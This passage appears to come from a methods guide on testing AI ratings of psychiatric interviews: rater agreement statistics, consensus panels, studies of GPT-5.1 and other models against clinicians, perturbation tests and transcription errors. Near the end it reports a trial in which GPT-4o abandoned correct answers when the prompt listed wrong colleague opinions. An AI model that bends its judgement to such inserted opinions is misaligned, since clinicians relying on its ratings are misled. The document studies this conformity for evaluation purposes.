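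A model's draft could influence raters in the same way. If they see it before rating, their agreement with the model will partly measure that influence. Raters may still need some background, for instance whether a patient who feels watched is in a legal dispute with the neighbours. The evaluator can give every rater the same factual summary without the diagnosis.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

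Suppose two clinicians rate delusions in 100 interviews.

| | Clinician B: present | Clinician B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A: present | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Clinician A: absent | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two clinicians agree in 20 + 60 = 80 of the 100 interviews, so percent agreement is 80%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If each clinician rated 30% of the interviews "present" at random, both would say "present" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of them and "absent" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so they would agree in 58%.

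Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With 100 interviews, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.71, so the estimate is rough.

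Kappa falls sharply when a finding is rare. Suppose the same clinicians rate mannerisms, and both say "present" in 2 interviews, both say "absent" in 78, and they again disagree in 20, 10 in each direction. Agreement is still 80%, but chance agreement is now 79%, so kappa is only 0.05. The clinicians agree well on who has no mannerisms but poorly on who has them. An evaluator would miss this difference by looking only at the 80%, and might conclude from kappa alone that the clinicians disagreed about everyone.

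Kappa also does not show whether one clinician has a lower threshold for rating a symptom as present. If clinician A alone had said "present" in all 20 interviews where the two disagreed about delusions, kappa would rise slightly, to 0.55, even though the disagreement would be entirely one-sided. The evaluator should therefore publish the four counts alongside kappa. If raters may also choose "not assessable", the table has nine cells, and the same formula applies.

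### The intraclass correlation

Severity scores need a different measure, because a disagreement between 2 and 3 matters less than one between 0 and 6. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between patients rather than from the raters or chance.

Different forms of the ICC can give different results for the same scores. Suppose clinician A scores five patients 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and clinician B scores them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The consistency form ignores the constant gap of one point and gives 1.0. The absolute-agreement form counts the gap as disagreement and gives 0.83. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model rates too high needs the absolute-agreement form.

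Ordinary correlations, such as the 0.84 for the Present State Examination, are also unaffected by constant gaps between raters. Even if one group of psychiatrists reported exactly twice as many symptoms as another for every patient, their totals would correlate perfectly.

A second choice is whether to report the reliability of a single rating or of an average. Averaging cancels out some of the raters' individual errors, so the ICC for an average is higher. With two raters and a single-rating ICC of 0.60, the ICC for their average is 2 × 0.60 ÷ (1 + 0.60) = 0.75. If the clinic will rely on one rating per patient, the figure to report is 0.60.

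The ICC also depends on how much the patients' symptoms vary. If all the patients have similar symptoms, differences between them account for little of the variation in ratings, and the ICC is lower even if the raters are just as careful. Two ICCs are comparable only if they are of the same form and come from similar patients.

### Settling disputes and keeping every rating

After measuring agreement, the evaluator needs one reference rating per item for most tests. A majority vote is quick but may repeat a common mistake, whereas a panel can go back to the recording and the definition. Lenz and colleagues used a panel of three psychiatrists who had all contributed to the current AMDP manual and taught the AMDP system. Each reviewed the videos alone, and then they discussed the ratings until all three agreed.

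A panel of three psychiatrists took about three hours per interview. A test with 300 interviews would therefore occupy such a panel for 900 hours, or 2,700 hours of psychiatrists' time if all three were busy throughout. To save time, two trained raters could score every interview and send the panel only their disagreements, plus a random sample of the ratings on which they agreed. Without the sample, nobody would notice errors that both raters made.

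Unanimity can also mean that two members gave in to the third. The file should therefore keep the ratings from before the discussion, as in these invented entries:

| Interview | Item | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Consensus | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Delusions | Present | Present | Present | Present | No dispute |
| 12 | Blunted affect | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Face responds when the patient talks about his daughter |
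| 13 | Hallucinations | Absent | Absent | Not assessable | Not assessable | Nobody asked |

If a model rates blunted affect "present" in interview 12, it agrees with one of the three trained psychiatrists, but if it rates delusions "absent", it contradicts all three. With only the consensus column, these two errors would look equal.

### Ten models and 108 clinicians

Lenz and colleagues tested people and models against their panel. AMDP-trained psychiatrists conducted three interviews of 24 to 33 minutes with the same actor, who had no script but received about an hour of clinical briefing for each role. The 108 clinicians, from three German hospitals, watched the recordings with the AMDP manual at hand and had 15 minutes afterwards to finish their ratings. They had a median of three years' experience in psychiatry, and 71% were doctors in specialist training. Most rated one interview, so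 each interview received 39 to 53 sets of ratings. The researchers corrected the transcripts by hand for the language models.

The table shows the share of the 100 items on which each side matched the panel. The figures for GPT-5.1 come from the majority-vote setup, with the AMDP definitions in the prompt.

| Interview | Clinicians, mean (range) | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1 without observation-dependent items |
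|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 79% (36–89%) | 81% | 85% |
| Mania | 68% (37–83%) | 76% | 81% |
| Schizophrenia | 58% (36–79%) | 60% | 66% |

None of the three differences between GPT-5.1 and the average clinician was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The clinicians differed far more from one another. Pairs of clinicians agreed on an average of 65.4% of the items, and some of that agreement is due to chance.

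The comparison also favours the model because it compares the model's majority vote with the ratings of individual clinicians. The clinicians' majority vote was right on 77% of the 300 items, compared with 72% for GPT-5.1. Clinics can rarely ask 40 clinicians to rate one patient, but the result shows that many of the clinicians' errors cancel out when their ratings are combined.

The two sides made different kinds of errors.

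| Panel's rating | Wrong rating | GPT-5.1 | Clinicians' most frequent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Present | 9 | 14 |
| Absent | Not assessable | 28 | 3 |
| Present | Absent | 5 | 6 |
| Present | Not assessable | 9 | 2 |
| Not assessable | Absent | 23 | 28 |
| Not assessable | Present | 10 | 16 |
| **Total** | | **84** | **69** |

Lenz and colleagues conclude that clinicians tend to infer too much from incomplete information, while GPT-5.1 applies a stricter standard of evidence. The counts support the claim about clinicians better than the claim about GPT-5.1. Clinicians mostly erred by giving a definite rating to items that the panel had found not assessable, and they made the reverse error only five times. GPT-5.1 was overcautious on 37 items, but it also gave a definite rating to 33 that the panel had found not assessable. A clinic therefore could not assume that the interview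 contained enough evidence whenever the model rated a symptom "absent".

Missing pictures partly explain why GPT-5.1 chose "not assessable" more often than the clinicians did. GPT-5.1 mostly left the nine observation-dependent items unrated, while individual clinicians chose "not assessable" for them only 3.9% of the time. On the other 91 items, the model still chose it more often than the clinicians' majority did (19.4% against 11.4%).

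Adding the AMDP definitions to the prompt did not reliably improve accuracy. Accuracy rose from 70% to 72% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview but fell from 66% to 53% for Qwen3-Next-80B, and the ten-model average fell from 63% to 61%. Lenz and colleagues suggest that larger models handle long instructions better, but do not rule out noise. Definitions that help people agree may therefore need to be tested separately with each model.

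The study also simulated using a model to settle disagreements between clinicians. The researchers formed 2,091 pairs of clinicians who had rated the same interview. The paired clinicians disagreed on 35.5% of items. The researchers replaced each disputed rating with a random choice between the two, with a board-certified colleague's rating or with GPT-5.1's. For depression, the random choice was accurate on 42% of disputed items, the colleague on 63% and GPT-5.1 on 69%. For mania, the figures were 46%, 68% and 71%. For schizophrenia, they were 41%, 59% and 52%, so the colleague was more accurate than the model.

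Random choice is a weak baseline because at most one of two disagreeing clinicians is right, so picking between them at random cannot exceed 50% accuracy on average. The board-certified group was also small, with only three members for schizophrenia, and the researchers had selected GPT-5.1 for its accuracy on the same three interviews. No clinician saw the model's rating and decided whether to accept it. The Central Institute of Mental Health, which led the work, cautions in its statement *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI’s Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* that the simulation cannot show whether AI improves assessment in everyday practice.

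The study included no real patients and only one interview per diagnosis, so we cannot tell from it why schizophrenia was hardest to rate. The disorder itself may be harder to rate, but the clinicians also found the actor less authentic in that role (7.1 out of 10, compared with 8.2 for depression and 7.9 for mania).

The panel worked from video but the model had only transcripts, so the model could fail an item that nobody could have rated from the text. A second panel that saw only the transcripts would separate these failures from the model's own errors. If the two panels disagree on an item, the evidence is missing from the transcript, but if they agree and the model gives a different rating, the model has misjudged evidence that was there.

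### Trained raters and models in psychosis-risk interviews

Larger studies with real participants have looked at people at high risk of psychosis, who have mild or brief psychotic symptoms. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 678 partial transcripts from 373 people. The interviews followed the PSYCHS, a semi-structured schedule that covers 15 types of symptom. Trained researchers had scored the severity and frequency of each symptom type from 0 to 6.

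Llama-3.3-70B, the most accurate model at identifying people at risk, reached an ICC of 0.74 with the researchers for severity and 0.75 for frequency. Zhu and colleagues compare this with 0.79 to 0.88 between trained raters on two older interviews. Trained raters reached 0.97 on the PSYCHS itself, but they scored written training cases, which are probably easier. The model was therefore somewhat less consistent with people than trained raters are with one another, although no human raters scored the same transcripts for a direct comparison.

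Agreement also varied widely between symptoms, which the average does not show. For severity ratings, the ICC was 0.86 for hearing things and 0.20 for erotomanic ideas, such as a false belief that a stranger is in love with the patient.

The model's scores tended to be too high, especially when the researchers had given a low score. It correctly classified 93% of the assessments that met the criteria for high risk but only 58% of those that did not. The second figure might be even lower in a clinic, because the comparison group consisted of healthy volunteers rather than patients with other disorders.

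Two experts examined the 15 cases in which the model's scores differed most from the researchers'. In eight, the model had treated an understandable experience, such as mistrust after bullying, as a symptom. In four, it had counted symptoms that belonged under another heading, and in one it had misread the situation. In the other two, the experts judged the model's score correct for the transcript, and the researchers may have used information from outside it. Such a review can reveal errors in the reference ratings, but only where the model disagrees with them. An evaluator should also include a sample of matching scores and not tell the reviewers which scores came from the model.

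*Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores* (Chen, Horga and Escola, 2026) reports a more favourable result from the same research programme. OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model, scored 24 symptoms from 1 to 7 on the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale. For the structured English interviews, its ICC with the human scores was 0.73. An earlier study found an ICC of 0.70 between human raters, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the model approaches human reliability.

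This conclusion is uncertain because it depends on which forms of the ICC are being compared. The 0.73 is for the average of two ratings and ignores constant differences between raters. The equivalent for a single rating is 0.73 ÷ (2 − 0.73) = 0.57. The earlier study did not report which form it used. If its 0.70 is for single ratings, people agreed with one another clearly better than the model agreed with them. If it is for averages, the two levels of agreement were about equal.

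The same study shows how a lenient measure can hide a failure. When the model read open-ended interviews instead of structured ones, its ICC fell to 0.42, and it underestimated the patients' total scores by about ten points on average. Yet the typical share of its scores within one point of the human score rose from 84% to 88%. The patients averaged only about 1.6 points per symptom, so a model that gave nearly everyone the lowest score would usually be within one point.

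In the structured interviews, o3-mini was better at predicting symptoms that patients report than symptoms that clinicians observe. This matches the weakness that Lenz and colleagues found, with real patients and another scale.

### What the reference means when experts differ

More training and better anchors will not remove every disagreement. *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* describes how explicit definitions made psychiatrists' diagnoses far more reliable, at least in research, which shifted attention to whether the diagnoses are valid. Experts who apply the same definition consistently may still be measuring the wrong thing.

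A consensus rating shows how a particular panel applies a particular manual. In the study by Lenz and colleagues, more than 70% of the clinicians disagreed with the panel on at least 42 of the 300 items, and GPT-5.1 also disagreed with it on 30 of these. The clinicians may have made the same mistake, or the panel may have followed the manual's rule on "not assessable" more strictly than clinics do. Much of the clinicians' apparent inaccuracy depends on that rule. A second, independent panel could check whether the disputed ratings depend on who sat on the first one.

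The evaluator can also preserve disagreement between clinicians by using the distribution of their ratings as the reference. Suppose seven of ten trained clinicians rate blunted affect "present" and three "absent". A model that gives a probability of 0.7 describes their opinion better than one that gives 0.99, although the second would score better against the consensus. A model that has to choose one rating can agree with at most seven of the ten. This method needs many raters per case, because three raters can only produce shares of 0, 33, 67 and 100%. It also counts widespread bad habits as evidence, such as rating symptoms "absent" without asking about them.

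Evaluators can check scores against the later course of illness, which does not depend on the raters' opinions at the interview. Zhu and colleagues report that structured psychosis-risk interviews predict who will develop psychosis with an AUC of 0.85. The research programme behind their data follows participants for up to two years, so an evaluator could test whether the model's scores predict psychosis as well as the researchers' scores do. Where the two disagree, the evaluator could use the outcomes to see which scores were more useful.

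The later course of a patient's illness is weak evidence of whether a single finding was rated correctly. A patient who heard voices on Monday may recover by Friday, but Monday's rating was still right. Treatment also changes the outcome. If a correct alarm about suicidal thoughts leads to good care and the patient comes to no harm, the alarm will look false in the follow-up data.

For items with critical consequences, such as suicidal thoughts, a clinic may not want to require experts to agree. It could count suicidal thoughts as "present" in the reference whenever at least one trained rater found them, and then apply its limit on misses. Some of those ratings will be mistaken, so a model that passes this test will probably raise more false alarms, and the clinic has to set aside time to check them.

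## How to test ratings when the same interview is worded, recorded or cut differently

After obtaining reference ratings, an evaluator checks whether the model still matches them when the same interview is worded, recorded or cut differently. A clinic may use a cheaper microphone, a typist may make more mistakes, or the software may split the recording at a different minute. Each test compares the model's rating of an original interview with its rating of a copy altered in a deliberate, controlled way. The alteration is called a perturbation, and the flip rate is the share of cases whose rating changes after it.

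### The procedure

1. Fix the baseline. Choose interviews with reference ratings, correct their transcripts against the recordings, and freeze the configuration, meaning the model together with its prompt, answer format, scoring rule and software.
2. Run the model several times on the unaltered interviews and count the ratings that change anyway.
3. Apply one perturbation at a time.
4. Ask clinicians whether the perturbation changed the correct rating.
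5. Compare the two ratings of each interview as a pair.

Step 2 is necessary because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same transcript can produce different ratings. If 2% of ratings change between runs on unaltered transcripts and 9% change after a paraphrase, the paraphrase probably has an effect. If 9% also change without any alteration, the model is unstable, but the test hasn't shown that it is sensitive to wording.

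*Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) separates differences caused by the transcript from differences caused by the language model. It gives three language models four transcripts of each speaker, one typed by people and three from different versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition program. Each model runs three times on every transcript. Each Whisper version produced only one transcript per speaker, so differences between the three runs can come only from the language model.

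Three runs are too few to reliably detect infrequent changes in a model's rating. If a model rates a case differently in one run out of ten, three runs will all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), while ten runs will all agree only 35% of the time.

In step 4, two clinicians read or listen to the altered passages without seeing the model's ratings. If each clinician spends two minutes per passage, 200 passages take about 13 hours combined. The evaluator removes any paraphrase that accidentally changed the meaning and reports how many were removed.

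### Changes that should and should not move a rating

Suppose an interviewer asks a patient whether he hears voices when nobody is there. The patient answers, "Yes, I hear voices at night", and the correct rating for hallucinations is "present". The table shows what should happen when the evaluator alters this exchange.

| Change | Altered exchange | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | "Yes, I heer voices at nihgt" | Present |
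| Paraphrase | "Yes, people talk to me at night and the room is empty" | Present |
| Irrelevant detail | "Yes, I hear voices at night. My flat is on the third floor" | Present |
| Microphone noise | The original answer with a fan in the background | Present, if a person can still understand it |
| Negated symptom | "No, I don't hear voices" | Absent |
| Another person's symptom | "My brother hears voices at night" | Not assessable |
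| Past symptom | "I heard voices two years ago, but never since" | Absent |
| Evidence removed | Question and answer both missing | Not assessable |

If the patient says only that his brother hears voices, the correct rating is "not assessable", because he has not said whether he hears any himself. If he adds that he hears none, the correct rating is "absent".

Patients often mention a symptom several times, so an evaluator who negates one mention has to change all the others to match. Otherwise the altered interview contradicts itself, which makes it a different test.

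For the changes in the upper half of the table, the evaluator reports the flip rate, and lower is better. For those in the lower half, the share of ratings that change to the correct answer is the useful figure. Suppose a model rated hallucinations "present" in 50 interviews. After the evaluator edits the interviews so that the patients deny hallucinations, the model rates 44 "absent", two "not assessable" and four still "present". The model passes in 88% of cases. The four unchanged ratings could put a psychotic symptom into the files of people who denied having it.

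A clinic needs both kinds of test, because a model that always answers "present" would pass the first kind and fail the second.

### When tidying a transcript removes the finding

In most medical specialties, a cleaner transcript contains the same evidence. In an MSE, the way a patient speaks is part of what the clinician rates. Consider this invented answer:

"I went to the, um, the … they have the keys. Keys, trees, it's all the same water."

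A typist might shorten it to "I went there, but they have the keys." The content is roughly the same, but the typist has removed the long pause, the abandoned sentence and the jump from "keys" to "trees". A clinician who read only the short version would have no reason to suspect disordered thought. If the model changes its rating of incoherence from "present" to "absent", it has rated the new text correctly, and the typist caused the error.

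The same perturbation can therefore be harmless for one item and destroy the evidence for another.

| Perturbation | Hallucinations | Incoherence | Slowed speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove fillers such as "um" | No effect | May remove evidence | May remove evidence |
| Rewrite in complete sentences | No effect if the content stays | Removes evidence | May remove evidence |
| Delete words at random | May delete the symptom or a "not" | May create a false finding | No effect if the pauses stay marked |
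| Misspell words | No effect if still readable | May resemble invented words | No effect |
| Shorten silences in the recording | No effect | Little effect | Removes evidence |

Most people and most language models paraphrase in fluent sentences, which can remove the irregularities being rated. When an item concerns speech or the form of thought, the evaluator should therefore leave the patient's words alone and change something else, such as the wording of the interviewer's questions or the speaker labels.

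### The flip rate and the paired test

Suppose a model rates delusions in 200 interviews, and then rates the same interviews after a perturbation that should make no difference.

| | Altered: present | Altered: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: present | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Original: absent | 3 | 137 | 140 |
| Total | 48 | 152 | 200 |

Of the 200 ratings, 18 change, a flip rate of 9% (95% confidence interval 6 to 14%). The direction of the changes is more worrying than their number, since 15 go from "present" to "absent" and only 3 go the other way.

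The exact McNemar test gives the probability of an imbalance at least this large if the perturbation had no systematic effect. It ignores the 182 ratings that stayed the same and treats each of the 18 changes as equally likely to go in either direction. The probability that three or fewer of the 18 go in a given direction is 988 ÷ 262,144, or 0.0038. Doubling it to allow for an imbalance in either direction gives p of about 0.008. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and the model is systematically losing findings. With nine changes in each direction, the flip rate would still be 9%, but p would be 1.

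Suppose that, according to the reference ratings, 50 of the 200 patients have delusions, and the model originally found 45 of them. Of the 15 findings it lost, 12 were correct, and of the three it gained, one was. It now finds 45 − 12 + 1 = 34 of the 50, so sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 68%, while accuracy has dropped only from 90% to 85%. Although only 9% of the ratings flipped, almost a third of the patients with delusions are now rated "absent".

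Evaluators should accept or reject a model based on whether its error rate on the altered interviews stays within the clinic's limit for that item, not on a p-value. With thousands of pairs, even a trivial imbalance in the direction of rating changes can be statistically significant, while a small test can miss a dangerous one. If all the changes go in the same direction, five give p = 0.06, and it takes six to get below 0.05. If only 1% of ratings change, an evaluator needs about 600 pairs to expect six changes.

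Both calculations assume 200 separate patients. If the 200 ratings were instead ten items from each of 20 interviews, one badly transcribed interview could change several ratings at once, and a confidence interval that treated them as independent would be too narrow. Testing 20 perturbations on 100 AMDP items makes 2,000 comparisons, of which up to 100 could be expected to fall below p = 0.05 by chance. The evaluator should therefore name the critical items and the most likely perturbations in advance and treat all other comparisons as exploratory.

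If the model can also answer "not assessable", the table has nine cells. All nine belong in the results, because a change from "present" to "absent" is more dangerous than a change from "present" to "not assessable".

### A stress test of medical language models

Published studies have used parts of this procedure on related tasks. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested seven models on 240 pairs of case descriptions, 40 for each of six perturbations: adding irrelevant detail, replacing medical terms with everyday language, making the patient's account conflict with the clinical findings, adding emotional language, telling events out of order, and changing the patient's demographic details. Senior clinicians wrote the cases, which came mostly from fields such as cardiology and neurology. The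 only psychiatric condition listed is somatic symptom disorder, so the study did not test MSE items.

The models performed similarly on the original versions. Everyday language had little effect on the four largest models, which each lost 2 of their 39 correct judgements about which complaint was most urgent. They differed more when the patient's account conflicted with the findings, for example when a patient denied drinking but had liver values typical of alcohol damage. The table shows the number of correct judgements in the 40 pairs of this kind.

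| Model | Correct before | Lost | Gained | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 | 9 | 5 | 29 |
| DeepSeek | 34 | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 | 4 | 0 | 35 |
| Qwen3-Max | 40 | 6 | 0 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed | 38 | 2 | 1 | 37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 9 | 2 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B, with extra medical training | 28 | 14 | 6 | 20 |

Shen and colleagues define the flip rate as the share of originally correct judgements that became wrong. It was 9 of 33 (27%) for GPT-5 and 2 of 34 (6%) for DeepSeek. The flip rate leaves out judgements that went from wrong to right, so it does not show that DeepSeek was right more often after the perturbation than before.

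The evidence for some of the conclusions is weaker than the article suggests. Comparing GPT-5 with DeepSeek gives p = 0.039, but comparing GPT-5's 9 losses with its 5 gains gives p of about 0.42, so its drop from 33 to 29 could easily be chance. For the model with extra medical training, the article cites p = 0.00049 as proof that the contradictions caused its losses, but the supplement labels this figure as a comparison with DeepSeek. The before-and-after comparison for that model, with 14 losses and 6 gains, gives p of about 0.12.

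The published examples also show why an evaluator should change one thing at a time. The example of irrelevant detail turns a terse clinical phrase about chest pain into a chatty first-person story about a television gala and a lost insurance card. If a model fails, the cause may be the detail or the conversational style. In the example of a contradiction, the patient claims in both versions that his diabetes is well controlled despite symptoms that suggest otherwise, so the pair mainly tests a change of style.

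Shen and colleagues warn that a model with a low flip rate may still extract almost nothing. The warning is sound, but their example, the compressed Qwen3-32B, fits it less well. It extracted little information from the noisy and emotional cases, but in a separate task it judged 37 of the 40 contradictory cases correctly, more than any other model except DeepSeek.

The study scored extraction by multiplying the share of facts a model found by the share of its stated facts that were right, then dividing by the logarithm of the answer's length in tokens (word fragments). The printed formula cannot give more than 1 for an answer of nine tokens or longer, yet the article reports averages of up to 6.5. The formula must be missing a scaling step, so the absolute values are hard to interpret.

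The study treated emotional phrases such as "I can't stop crying" as noise. That is reasonable for a suspected heart attack, but in an MSE the crying is a finding. With emotional language, GPT-5's extraction score fell by 39%, while those of DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro rose by 25% and 40%, and the article recommends Gemini 3 Pro for psychiatric intake. However, a model that filtered out emotional phrases would score well in this test and miss findings in a psychiatric interview.

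Tests that use contradictory information can't be applied directly to the mental state examination either. In the study, the correct answer followed the laboratory values over the patient's account, but the AMDP system requires the patient's own account for hallucinations. If a patient denies hearing voices and then whispers replies to an empty chair, the clinicians have to agree on the correct rating before anyone can test a model on it.

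### Spelling errors, formats and group opinion

In *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered texts in 18 ways, seven at the level of letters, seven of words and four of sentences, each at three strengths. At the highest strength, each letter had a 7% chance of being altered and each word a 20% chance. Twelve models then sorted texts by mental disorder and wrote emotionally supportive replies, but neither task is an MSE item.

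Sorting accuracy fell as the alterations became stronger. Simpsybot, a model specialised in mental health, dropped from 50% to 21%. On the writing task, GPT-4.1, another language model, scored the replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell from 4.59 to 1.92 out of 5. Xiong and colleagues describe the specialised models as generally more robust on this task, but those models started lower, at 3.1 to 3.6, so their scores had less room to fall. The article's text also describes Simpsybot as the least robust at sorting, while a table places it third.

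Testing at three strengths is worth copying because it shows where performance begins to fall. But the highest strength is severe: if every letter has a 7% chance of deletion, about 30% of five-letter words lose at least one letter. Speech-recognition software usually substitutes or omits whole words and rarely causes this kind of damage, so evaluators of transcript models should give whole-word errors more weight than typing mistakes.

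Some of the 18 alterations can change the correct answer. One alters negation, and deleting 20% of words will remove a given "not" in one case out of five. A model that follows the new meaning would then lose points even though it read the text correctly. Clinicians would have to sort these cases before anyone could use the benchmark's method for MSE items.

Reformatting a case is a milder change. Fong, Carollo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-Based Large Language Models Across Versions*, presented 46 real psychiatric cases, 43 of them in Italian, once as a continuous narrative and once as a bulleted outline. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1 each suggested diagnoses in three runs per condition. Two clinical psychologists, who did not know the format, scored each diagnosis 1 if it matched the psychiatrist's, 0.5 if it was closely related and 0 if it was different.

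The format made no statistically significant difference for either model. With GPT-5.1, the mean score was 0.92 to 0.95 for narratives and 0.86 to 0.88 for outlines, depending on the prompt. Narratives scored higher in all three comparisons, and also in all three with GPT-3.5, by 0.02 to 0.08 points. It is therefore quite possible that outlines lower scores slightly.

The analysis may have obscured differences between formats because it used trimmed means, which leave out the highest and lowest scores. In every condition, at least three-quarters of GPT-5.1's scores were perfect, so trimming the lowest scores removed many of the failures that a robustness test is meant to find. Fong and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent stability may partly reflect scores near the maximum. Counting the cases that were right in one format and wrong in the other would have been more informative.

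The study tested diagnosis, and an outline can contain everything needed for that task. An outline of an interview, however, leaves out how the patient spoke, so for items such as incoherence, an evaluator would have to treat converting the interview to bullet points as removing evidence.

Models can also change an answer when the prompt includes other people's answers. *A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment*, published in 2025, gave GPT-4o, now an old model, three multiple-choice tasks: matching circles, identifying a brain tumour on a scan, and judging from a child's drawing of a house whether the child had depression, ADHD or typical development. In some sessions, the prompt first listed answers attributed to colleagues. Each condition had ten sessions.

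| Task | No opinions | Five wrong opinions | Mixed opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 10 of 10 correct | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Brain tumour | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Child's drawing | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The trial's conclusion is that conformity increases with diagnostic uncertainty, but three tasks are too few to establish this because they also differ in their images and answer options. The correct answer for the drawing came from expert consensus, so giving weight to five psychiatrists who disagree with it is not obviously irrational. The trial did not test MSE items, and ten sessions per condition cannot show how often the effect would occur across patients.

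The method is still easy to adapt. A psychiatric file often contains sentences such as "The team does not consider him psychotic". An evaluator can add this sentence to a transcript in which the patient describes a clear delusion, and the opposite opinion to a transcript without a delusion. Neither addition changes the evidence in the interview, so the ratings should stay the same.

### Interviews in pieces

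Many systems process an interview in pieces. The documentation application tested in Berlin condensed each recording in segments of about five minutes. If a patient says in minute four that he hears voices and explains in minute six that he meant his neighbours' television, a cut in minute five separates the statement from its correction.

To test whether ratings depend on where an interview is cut, an evaluator moves all the cuts by one or two minutes and compares the ratings. The content is the same for a human reader, so any rating changes beyond the rate seen when the model is rerun on identical input are errors. The test cases should include interviews in which the patient corrects an earlier statement, because a random sample may contain very few corrections near a cut.

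Shortening the interview requires a different test because the correct ratings can change. If the recording stops after 20 of 30 minutes, a symptom that the patient described in minute ten should still be rated "present", but one that came up only in minute 25 should become "not assessable". To score the result, the evaluator needs to know when the evidence for each item occurs. Clinicians can note these times while making the reference ratings, which takes a few seconds per item and saves them from watching the recording again.

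### What speech recognition leaves out and adds

The usual measure of a transcript's quality is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. In a 100-word answer, omitting ten "ums" gives a rate of 10%, while omitting one "not" gives a rate of 1% but may reverse a finding.

In *WER is Unaware*, clinicians compared what people said in doctor–patient conversations with the automatic transcripts and judged the clinical impact of each discrepancy. Word error rate and other common measures correlated poorly with their judgements. An evaluator therefore cannot accept a speech-recognition program based on its word error rate alone and has to examine which words the program gets wrong.

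Transcription errors may be more frequent in the sentences that matter most. *Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy* (2020) reports a word error rate of 25% overall and 34% in sentences that clinicians had identified as related to harm. The system it tested is old, but the comparison is easy to repeat with a current one.

Newer speech recognition programs make fewer errors. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* reports word error rates of 8.6 to 10.1% for three versions of Whisper on recordings of older people speaking freely. Missing words accounted for 4.1 to 4.6 percentage points, and a disproportionate share of them were hesitations. These omissions would barely affect a reader's understanding of what the speaker said, but they would remove some of the evidence a model needs to rate slowed or blocked thinking.

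Transcription programs also correct speakers' mistakes. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (2025) tested WhisperX, which builds on Whisper, on a collection of slips of the tongue. When speakers got a sound wrong, WhisperX wrote the intended word in 81% of cases and what they actually said in 2%. When they used a wrong word, it wrote the intended word in 43% of cases and the word they actually said in 31%. The study counts both outcomes as accurate, giving 83% for sound errors and 74% for word errors. Rating an MSE item such as invented words requires a transcript of what the person actually said, so the relevant figures are 2% and 31%. The speakers were not patients, and a program may treat the invented words of psychosis differently from ordinary slips.

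Dictation systems can also miss quiet speech. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), every system tested had a word error rate of 0.8 to 2.5% on normal speech, but four of them left out 26 to 32% of whispered words. The losses were concentrated in some of the 16 whispered clips, with at least half the words wrong or missing in 5 or 6 clips and almost all the words missing in 2 to 4. The recordings were not psychiatric, but depressed patients often speak quietly, and a whispered "yes" may be the whole answer to a question about suicide.

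Part of the problem can come from the speech detector, which decides whether anyone is speaking. In the same comparison, a version of Whisper whose detector discarded audio had a word error rate of 1% on normal speech and 43% on whispered speech, where nearly all the errors were missing words. A version without this fault had an error rate of 2% on whispered speech. An evaluator who finds missing answers should therefore ask the vendor about the detector before blaming the recognition model.

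Some transcription programs add words. *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (2026) describes repeated or unrelated phrases that nobody said. *WhisperD* (2025) reports that when people with dementia spoke, Whisper tended to omit "uh" and "um", returned nothing when a speaker's voice was too low, and invented text when it failed to recognize the speech. An invented sentence in a psychiatric transcript could look like a symptom. To test for invented text, an evaluator can play the system long silences, ward noise without speech, and an interview with a patient who does not answer. The patient's part of the transcript should be empty, so any word in it is an error.

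### Errors that depend on the illness

Speech-recognition errors in psychiatric interviews can be related to the finding being rated, rather than adding random noise to every rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found more transcription errors in people with more disorganised thought, with a correlation of 0.24. The relationship is weak, but it makes transcripts somewhat less reliable for the patients whose speech most needs an exact record. *Predicting Ultra-High Risk Outcomes Using Linguistic and Acoustic Measures* raises the same concern about screening for psychosis risk, because speech-recognition programs make more errors when speech is not fluent.

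If the program repairs broken sentences, the model will miss incoherence. If the program garbles accented or mumbled speech, the model may find incoherence in a patient who has none. The paired test can show which error is more common.

*Reading Between the Lines* also mentions research in which patterns of transcription errors helped to detect dementia. A model that used such errors might score well in a study, then rate the same patient differently after an update to the speech-recognition program changed the errors. Running the same recordings through two programs and comparing the ratings would expose this.

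There is some evidence that imperfect transcripts are good enough for diagnosing schizophrenia. *Combining automatic speech recognition with semantic natural language processing in schizophrenia* calls the combination a "robust and efficient method" for this. The study classified people by how closely related the meanings of their words were. This measure can tolerate many small errors because it draws on the entire text. A rating of suicidal thoughts may depend on one sentence, so the study provides little evidence that automatic transcripts are good enough for that purpose.

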